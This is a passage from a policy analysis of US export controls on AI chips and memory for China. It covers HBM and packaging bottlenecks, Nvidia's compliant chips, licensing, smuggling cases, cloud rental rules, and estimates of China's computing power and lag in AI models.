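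The middle figure for memory is a SemiAnalysis forecast, also from September 2025, that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That total now looks unachievable in 2026 but plausible over the next twelve months. If CXMT devotes 10,000 wafers a month to HBM and each has room for 500 dies, it would produce 60 million dies a year, enough for 7.5 million stacks if everything worked. Yields of 20% to 30% would reduce that to 1.5 million to 2.25 million, which is consistent with the forecast. The low case assumes a slow start and 1 million stacks. The high case adds the 1.4 million stacks that Huawei would have left if it had used its stockpile only for TSMC's dies. That assumption is generous because SMIC's dies needed memory too.

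Data on packaging are the most limited. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, so its packagers evidently managed about 300,000 in 2025. In the high case, they would finish 900,000 processors a year, assuming that they can process 5,000 interposer wafers a month, that each wafer supplies 20 processors, and that 75% of the processors survive packaging.

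| Limit on yearly output, in processors | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 250,000 | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 125,000 | 250,000 | 425,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 300,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| Output (the smallest of the three) | 125,000 | 250,000 | 425,000 |

Memory is the limiting input in every column, though logic dies would be if their low figure and the high memory figure were both right. If packaging still ruins a quarter of the processors, the range falls to about 95,000 to 320,000. The estimate leaves out smuggled memory, which would raise it, and the memory that CXMT sells to Huawei's rivals, which would lower it.

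People in the industry also told Reuters that Chinese designers had failed to increase output because they lacked advanced memory. The price rises are weaker evidence, because the worldwide boom in AI data centres has made memory expensive for everyone. Still, a shortage of logic dies or packaging would not explain why designers want memory made at a 20% yield.

Memory may not remain the limit for long. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's 70% yield with the same 10,000 wafers a month, it could make 5.25 million stacks, enough for about 650,000 processors. Logic dies would then become the constraint, on the middle estimate of their supply. Huawei also announced in September 2025 that its 2026 Ascend chips would use HBM of its own design. It still needs a factory to make that memory, and Chinese factories have the same stacking problems regardless of who designs it. Another option is to put fewer stacks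 on each processor, which would allow more processors to be made but deliver data to each one more slowly.

The export control on high-bandwidth memory now holds back Ascend production more than any other control. The memory needs no servicing once it is in the processor, but the buyer needs millions of new stacks every year, which gives the supplier leverage. A chip designer that depends on a foundry also needs continuing supply, which is why TSMC's withdrawal hurt Huawei's phones within months.

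### The scorecards

The foundry ratings apply to September 2020. The memory and packaging ratings apply to December 2024, when Washington first restricted packaging equipment.

| | Foundry work | High-bandwidth memory | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | High | High | Medium |
| Concentration | High, but false customers got through | High: three makers | Low: capable Chinese companies |
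| Service dependence | High: every batch needs the foundry | Low | Low |
| Absorption | Medium: SMIC could follow, with low yields | Medium: working stacks, mostly scrap | High |
| Volume | High: millions of dies | High: millions of stacks | High: hundreds of thousands of processors |
| Later | Three years for phone chips; over five to match the lost process | About 3–4½ years behind, partly from earlier weakness | Little delay known |
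| Fewer | Phones: yes, by a wide margin; AI chips: yes, until the leak | Yes, since the stockpile ran down | No shortage known |
| Worse | At least one generation | Closer to HBM3 than HBM3E | Lower yield in early 2025 |
| Dearer | Yes, through low yields | Several times the price through unofficial channels | Unknown |
| Effect of the control itself | Large for phones; much smaller for AI chips because of at least 2 million diverted dies | Small in 2025, large by late 2026 | Small as denial; some value as a check on foundries |
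| Confidence | High on phones, medium on AI chips | Medium | Low |

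## Finished AI chips and rented computing

A Chinese AI company needs Huawei's scarce Ascend processors less if it can get Nvidia's. Since October 2022 Chinese companies have bought chips that Nvidia redesigned to comply with the American rules, better chips sold under American licences, and smuggled chips. They have also rented chips located in other countries. The American government has tried to limit all four practices, renting last.

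### Thresholds and the chips that fit under them

The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both thresholds, the second one exactly, so officials had evidently set them to include it. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both, Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and left the processor alone. It sold the modified A100 in China as the A800, and the modified version of its faster H100 as the H800. Slower links cause some delay when many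 chips share a job, but each chip calculated as fast as before. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. It replaced the link-speed test with one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could have sold several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to use together. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and a second tier covered somewhat weaker chips.

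Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one part of the second tier began, and its density is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which another part began. An H100 does 6.7 times as much calculation. But the rules did not limit memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35. The H20 is therefore poor for training a large model but good for running a finished one, which spends much of its time waiting for memory. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies once had on order equaled about 195,000 H100s in calculation but more than 1.3 million in memory speed.

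### Licences, and a government that discouraged its own buyers

Washington required licences for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, or about 370,000 chips at the average price of the Chinese orders. In August it agreed to give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. By then the Chinese internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials were urging companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, or about 4,000 chips at the same average price.

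The H200, which President Trump agreed to license in December 2025, is a much better chip. Its TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the original threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That admits the H200 but excludes Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose B200 scores about 36,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions:

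- The sales must not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must not be a military user or otherwise barred, and must screen its own customers so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

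Under the last condition, Taiwanese-made chips pass through American customs, where the government can collect its 25% tariff. The cap of one half leaves plenty of room because American customers bought the H200 in large numbers before the rule existed.

Beijing again limited the trade. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told to stop H200s, then reported later that month that Beijing had cleared the first purchases by a few large companies. In February Nvidia said that Washington had approved small amounts but that the company had earned nothing from them. Its interim chief executive said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China, which implies that it had shipped some after February, but the number delivered is unclear. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to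 secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

Since August 2025, part of the shortage of legal Nvidia chips in China has resulted from Beijing's choice rather than the American export control. The Chinese government wants Huawei and its rivals to have customers. Chinese AI companies evidently still want Nvidia's chips, since they have kept renting and smuggling them.

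Losing sales in China has cost Nvidia little so far. China once provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. That revenue is now $107.6 billion a quarter, 110% more than a year earlier, and customers elsewhere buy all Nvidia can make. Companies in CoCom countries could not easily replace the sales they gave up, which was one reason they lobbied so hard against the embargo.

### Estimates of smuggling

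Nobody has a count of the smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published one of the better-known estimates in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Using press reports about individual smuggling networks and other indirect evidence, they put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The Financial Times concluded from contracts, company filings and accounts from people in the trade that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. Dealers were charging about $489,000 for a rack of eight B200s, roughly 50% more than in the United States. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips, or about 65,000 a year if the pace held.

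A later, much larger estimate from the research group Epoch AI put the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the difference comes from the unit, because one B200 counts as more than two H100s. The ranges are wide because almost all the evidence comes from cases that reporters and prosecutors happened to find.

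Those cases are large by any earlier standard. They mostly involve buyers in third countries, false paperwork or both.

- Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia and may have held Nvidia chips.
- Florida prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 over 400 A100s that had reached China and newer chips that had not.
- A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case, made public in December 2025, that covered at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.
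- New York prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They alleged that a South-East Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million of them went there within a few weeks in spring 2025.

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking them there. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, had diverted chips. He said the company was later unwilling to let Nvidia inspect some of them. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

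### Renting a chip that stays abroad

When a company rents computing, the chips don't move. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014.

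As a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary could rent advanced chips from a nearby data centre without a licence, although since November 2023 it has needed one to receive the same chips anywhere in the world. The bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

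ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, used this freedom in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company's Singapore subsidiary rented the chips from Nscale, a British cloud company, and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. No one has identified a rule that ByteDance broke. A single deal gave it access to chips that no American licence would have let it import.

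### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" chips because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Besides changing the rules for foundries and packagers, the bureau made two changes that affect finished chips.

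The first covers data centres anywhere abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case. The duty continues after delivery, so a data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence too. Those that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show a user.

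The second change requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Customers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The commerce secretary can add other countries, and the bureau warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

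A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would exceed it sixfold. Data centres networked to work as one count as a single data centre, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. With 760 chips, which is beneath the threshold, the same run would take about five months. The threshold would therefore slow a company that wanted to repeat the leading Chinese effort of 2024, but not stop it. It should constrain newer models more, because they generally need far more computing to train. It constrains running finished models much less, because a company can split users' questions among a dozen unrelated data centres and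 stay below the threshold at each.

### Who will enforce it

The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to enforce. ByteDance's main business is recommending videos, and a chip used for that can also train a language model. Only the data centre's operator might be able to tell how a chip is being used, and often the operator can't see what its customers are running.

The rule therefore makes cloud companies responsible for policing their best customers. CoCom's members relied on sellers of large computers in the same way, and the Bucy task force doubted that a seller would report a good customer. An operator with a client like Nscale's has even less reason to report it. The rule also depends on what an exporter knows, so an exporter benefits from not looking closely, although the bureau requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns their customers.

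The bureau has had few people to check up on them. In 2025 a single American export control officer covered the whole of South-East Asia. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five, so it is hard to tell whether smugglers will move to a sixth. Moving should help less with rented computing, because that part of the rule applies worldwide. But the rule is written for exports and overseas data centres, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American cloud company is not an export.

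The Commerce Department, which is in charge of enforcement, resisted the rule while the Treasury, the State Department and the trade representative pushed for it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an agency report of CNN's account. The department's own Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Trump defended the department's delay in acting against Megaspeed, saying that earlier action could have caused a "blow-up with China". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless called the rule the first "good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half.

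China's foreign ministry called the US chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Beijing had just extended its pause on rare earth controls by only two months. That pause, the American suspension of the rule on blacklisted companies' affiliates, and the deadline for data centres to obtain licences all fall between January and mid-February 2027, so each licence decision will be something to bargain with.

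Nvidia has so far reacted faster than either government. In early November, before the rule, it set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Morales (2026), *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, describes a report that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had been told to suspend shipments to four of the five countries. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its location-checking software, Fleet Intelligence. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that using it had been largely voluntary.

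The Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even at $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, Nvidia's data-centre revenue implies sales of more than 2 million chips in the latest quarter, so the software covers the equivalent of less than 5% of one quarter's sales. It can show that an honest operator's chips are where they should be, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

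Nvidia also supports a law that would give the remote access rule a firmer legal basis. That would matter in court because the bureau said for years that renting computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about past rentals significant but open to challenge.

### Drivers, repairs and the off switch

An AI chip depends on its maker much less than a lithography machine does. It has few moving parts and doesn't need an engineer to recalibrate it. It needs driver software and Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, but anyone can download them, and old versions keep working. A smuggled chip comes without a warranty, but a repair trade has developed. In July 2025, Reuters found about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, including one that repaired up to 500 a month.

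Chips also become obsolete before wear matters much. If 10% fail beyond repair each year (an invented figure), 73% still work after three years, but by then Nvidia is selling chips that do more than twice as much. A DUV lithography machine can stay useful for decades, so its maker has a long time in which to withhold parts and service.

A customer who rents AI chips keeps none of the hardware, and the owner can end access within minutes. No Cold War product, and nothing else in the AI supply chain, depends so completely on continued service. Yet this dependence denied China nothing for four years, because no rule required the owners to cut off Chinese customers. A government can use such dependence to deny capability only if it can make the supplier end the service.

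### When a buyer needs thousands

A control on AI chips should withstand some smuggling, because buyers need chips in large numbers and each smuggled chip reduces the shortage by only one. By contrast, the embargo on the propeller machines had failed once eight of them reached Leningrad. The four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024. If Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is right, smugglers delivered about 11% as many to all of China.

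But the leaks are far larger than they were in the Cold War. Werner Bruchhausen's network, the best-known smuggler of chipmaking equipment in that period, exported about $6 million of it. The $510 million of servers in the New York case is more than twenty times as much after inflation, and prosecutors say they moved within weeks. AI chips are easy to divert in bulk because they are a standard product, made in the millions and sold through a long chain of dealers. They are also small for their price and work as soon as someone plugs them in, whereas smuggled chipmaking tools were useful only to a factory that knew how to run them.

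A country also needs far more chips than a company does. The median estimate of 140,000 leaked chips would leave Chinese industry as a whole very short, but it is 68 times the number that DeepSeek used for V3. Leaks of this size do limited harm if the aim is to keep Chinese AI use small, but a great deal if it is to stop a few leading companies from training strong models. Similarly, the Soviet armed forces gained more from smuggled equipment than Soviet industry did because they needed less of it.

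Renting weakens the protection that volume provides more than smuggling does, because a large order is no longer an obstacle. A cloud company can order ten thousand chips openly, get Nvidia's help installing them and rent them all to one Chinese customer. Until November 2026 the limit was the cloud company's willingness to build. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no figure for the computing power involved. Without one, it will be hard to judge how much the new rule takes away.

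### The scorecards

The ratings for chip sales apply to October 2022, and those for rented access to November 2026.

| | Sales of finished chips | Rented access |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | High | High for the chips, low for the business of renting them |
| Concentration | High among makers, low among dealers | Low: many cloud companies in many countries, nearly all using American chips |
| Service dependence | Low | High: access ends when the owner ends it |
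| Absorption | Medium: expert use at once, slower copying | High: nothing to install or copy |
| Volume | High: hundreds of thousands | High: hundreds to many thousands for each customer |
| Later | Newest chips never sold legally; smuggled ones arrived anyway | No delay before November 2026 |
| Fewer | Yes, though smuggling offset part of the loss and Beijing caused some of it | Too early to tell |
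| Worse | Yes for legal chips: slower links, then far less calculation | No: the same chips as other customers |
| Dearer | About 50% more for smuggled chips in mid-2025, and rising in late 2026 | Unknown |
| Effect of the control itself | Large on legal supply, moderate after diversion | None until November 2026; possibly large if Washington enforces the rule |
| Confidence | High on the legal limits, low on the quantity smuggled | Low |

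## How much computing power China has, and how much of the gap the controls explain

Each control limits one source of chips, and a Chinese AI company can often make up part of the loss in other ways, such as renting chips or buying Huawei's. The combined effect of the controls therefore appears only in China's total computing power and in the models that Chinese companies build with it.

### Counting the chips

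Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second divided by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to add up the chips that Chinese companies could use by early 2026.

| Source | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
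| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low end of the range for the total is the sum of the four low figures, and the high end is the sum of the four high ones. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide if the four separate ranges are right. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, independently estimated the total from the computing that Chinese models need for training and use, and got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

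The leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China can use about 14% of the total. Other estimates are lower mainly because they leave out some of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting neither smuggled nor rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. On the same definitions, ChinaTalk's numbers give similar shares of the world total, with 6% for legal purchases and Huawei's chips and 9% for all the chips inside China. This is only weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI.

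An official Chinese speech, which a reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to, put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, since an H100 does almost one petaflop. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China are equal to 1.8 million H100s.

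Counting operations is a crude measure of computing power. Huawei's chips may fall short of their rated speed, while Nvidia's H20 is much better at running finished models than its operation count suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on chips rented abroad, because of network delays. That seems too pessimistic, since a training job that runs entirely inside one Malaysian data centre hardly needs a fast link to Beijing.

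China's share of the chips that companies own has been falling. Huawei will make about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI expects that fraction to fall to about a hundredth by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers led Chinese developers by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The Washington think tank Brookings puts the gap at several months or more.

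The gap looks smaller in test scores. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence calculations that put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. The June figure came after GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, led a world ranking for autonomous programming tasks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

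Small percentage gaps in test scores can understate a real difference. A model that answers 92 out of 100 questions correctly scores about 3% lower than one that answers 95, but it makes 60% more mistakes. Scores also bunch together as a test becomes too easy, and the gap can change sharply whenever either side releases a new model. The estimates in months are rough too, but they measure lead time, which is what an embargo is supposed to protect.

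RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, which was somewhat early, judging by the 2026 estimates. It also argued that the two countries' models could converge in test scores while the United States kept far more computing power, and that has happened.

### Why a sevenfold gap shrinks to months

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by both Epoch AI's figures and Wang's, but national totals exaggerate the gap between individual developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the world's total probably doesn't go to leading-edge models. OpenAI's share is about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, which is less than China has. But Chinese developers have to share their country's total.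 Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

Methods also spread much faster than chips. Researchers publish papers, companies release models for anyone to download, and staff change jobs. A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments and train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese developers, along with export controls and immature Chinese chips.

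A large gap in chips can mean a short delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developers each year use four times as much computing power as the year before, and that better methods let everyone get three times as much out of the same chips each year. The leaders' effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with a seventh as many chips, growing at the same rate and using the same methods, would need ln 7 ÷ ln 12 = 0.78 years, or a little over nine months, to reach the leaders' present level. If methods did not improve, the delay would be ln 7 ÷ ln 4 = 1.4 years.

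The nine months do not confirm Wang's estimate, because different growth rates would give a different answer. But faster growth always means that a given shortage of chips causes a shorter delay. It also makes each month of delay matter more, as it did with memory chips in the 1980s, because the leaders do more in that time.

### What the shortage still restricts

Training on a very large scale needs many chips in one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

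Chinese chips are also harder to train on. Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and found that Chinese developers used Western chips for more than 90% of a sample of their language models from 2017 to 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

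A shortage of computing power also limits how many people can use a model, because every answer takes computing. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although lower prices may explain some of the difference. Chinese developers can partly avoid the limit by releasing their models openly for others to run. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping those models spread.

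Experiments probably suffer most, because they get whatever chips are left over from training and serving customers. Suppose a Chinese developer has 50,000 chips and needs 20,000 for its main training run and 20,000 to serve customers, which leaves 10,000 for experiments. A rival with 350,000 chips, the same training run and the same number of customers has 310,000 left, so a sevenfold gap in total chips becomes a 31-fold gap in chips for experiments. In practice the rival would use some of the surplus for a bigger model and more customers, so the gap would spread across training, serving and experiments.

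Chinese developers describe their limits in similar terms. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2023 that he had "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible" because he wanted to run larger experiments. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 leading figures in Chinese AI played down the prospect of overtaking the United States and pointed to the gap in computing. They have some reason to exaggerate the gap, since they want better chips, but admitting weakness is also awkward for companies trying to attract customers and investors.

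### What companies do when they lose American goods

The best statistical evidence on controls against China concerns an earlier rule, the "China Military Catch-All Rule" of June 2007. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. The draft covered 77 categories of product, but after public comments officials dropped 18 and kept 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only goods from the 18 dropped categories.

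The restricted companies' imports of the listed goods fell sharply, by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The same companies then invested more in research than the comparison group:

- spending on research and development rose by 49.1%;
- patent applications rose by 41.3%, and those related to the restricted goods by 65.1%;
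- the number of active inventors rose by 30.4%.

Private companies produced most of this response. Their sales fell by 3.4% even as they invented more. According to a short summary on a Harvard website, the study found that controls deter innovation, but the September 2025 paper reports the opposite.

The most striking result is that related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods rose by 361%, though from a tiny base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies a rise from about one application a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. The invoices that identify these suppliers begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same companies were already supplying the same customers before 2007. Successful inventors were probably more likely to still be supplying those customers by 2014, which could exaggerate the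 effect.

Some of the other results also weaken under different methods. When the researchers matched each restricted company with a very similar one, the patent results held but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Only some of the increases were significant under a third method, which covered far fewer companies because it required complete records.

Companies can file more patents without producing a working substitute, and the study doesn't show whether the inventions made the companies more productive. It supports Ansgar Baums's claim that controls encourage the target to innovate, but it can't show how long China would need to replace an EUV machine.

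*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a very preliminary draft, examines a measure closer to the current controls, the Entity List. This American blacklist included 715 Chinese organisations by the end of 2023. Blacklisted companies filed more patents. Around the announcements, their Chinese suppliers' share prices rose and their American suppliers' fell. The draft also cites a more mixed result from Han and colleagues, who found that sanctions on upstream sectors reduced Chinese companies' innovation, productivity and profits, while sanctions on downstream sectors increased all three. If that holds for chips, withholding upstream machines and tools would do more harm than withholding finished products, which mostly gives Chinese competitors more customers.

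The controls have hurt American companies too. The US Census Bureau's *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026) found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It measured the damage using the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected American companies became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. Losing one market evidently weakened some exporters elsewhere, though Nvidia has so far been an exception.

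### How China differs from the Soviet Union

The Soviet lag had mostly domestic causes, and several of those are missing in China. Soviet factories answered to planners, while China's AI developers compete for customers in a very large home market. Chinese chip designers have more buyers than they can supply, so they learn from real use of their products, which Soviet computer factories rarely did. Chinese companies also draw on foreign experience, including that of the former ASML engineers who built the Shenzhen prototype. But Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay and more computing power, so the chip shortage may itself be driving away some of the people China needs.

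These differences weaken the Cold War comparison in two ways. First, a capable buyer will copy a technology sooner, so the long Soviet delays are a poor guide to any step that Chinese engineers can learn from products they already have. Second, when a capable buyer still lacks something, more of the shortage is due to the control. Chinese companies would probably have used nearly all of a million good chips, while a Soviet ministry would have wasted many of them.

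The Soviet Union had no close equivalent to China's own chokepoints. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Washington had to resume Nvidia chip sales to restart China's shipments of essential materials, according to SemiAnalysis. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

Allied agreement is also looser than it was under CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China seems a less direct threat to most American allies than the Soviet Union did and matters far more to their trade.

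The main Cold War finding applies more strongly today because China can retaliate and governments agree less closely. Even CoCom's embargo, with a common enemy and little trade at stake, leaked wherever several countries could supply a machine. Governments that need Chinese minerals and customers should find it even harder to make many suppliers comply, so a control that depends on one or two firms is more valuable now than it was then.

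CoCom's members tried to keep technology from the Soviet armed forces while allowing civilian trade, but many technologies had both military and civilian uses, and American officials pressed for wider controls. Lind and Mastanduno see the same pressure for wider controls today, because Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages Chinese companies and the armed forces to share technology. They warn that a longer list is harder to enforce and gives supplier countries more reason to defect.

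### What China would have had without the controls

China used to account for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which gives a rough idea of what it might have bought without the controls. The makers were already selling all they could produce, so any extra chips for China would have come out of the American share. If China had received 20% of the computing power added since 2022 instead of 10%, the United States would have 62%, a ratio of about three to one instead of seven to one. With the invented growth rates above, the follower's delay would be about five and a half months instead of nine, so the controls would account for nearly four months of the American lead.

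China might have lagged in computing power even without the controls, because its companies have less money to spend. Brookings blames the shortage on limited capital as well as on the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If Chinese companies together spent five times as much as Alibaba, their total would be less than a seventh of what those four planned. If they had spent the same amount without the controls, the gap would be about as wide as it is now. But they would surely have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so the controls probably explain more than a small part of the present gap in computing power, and perhaps nearly half.

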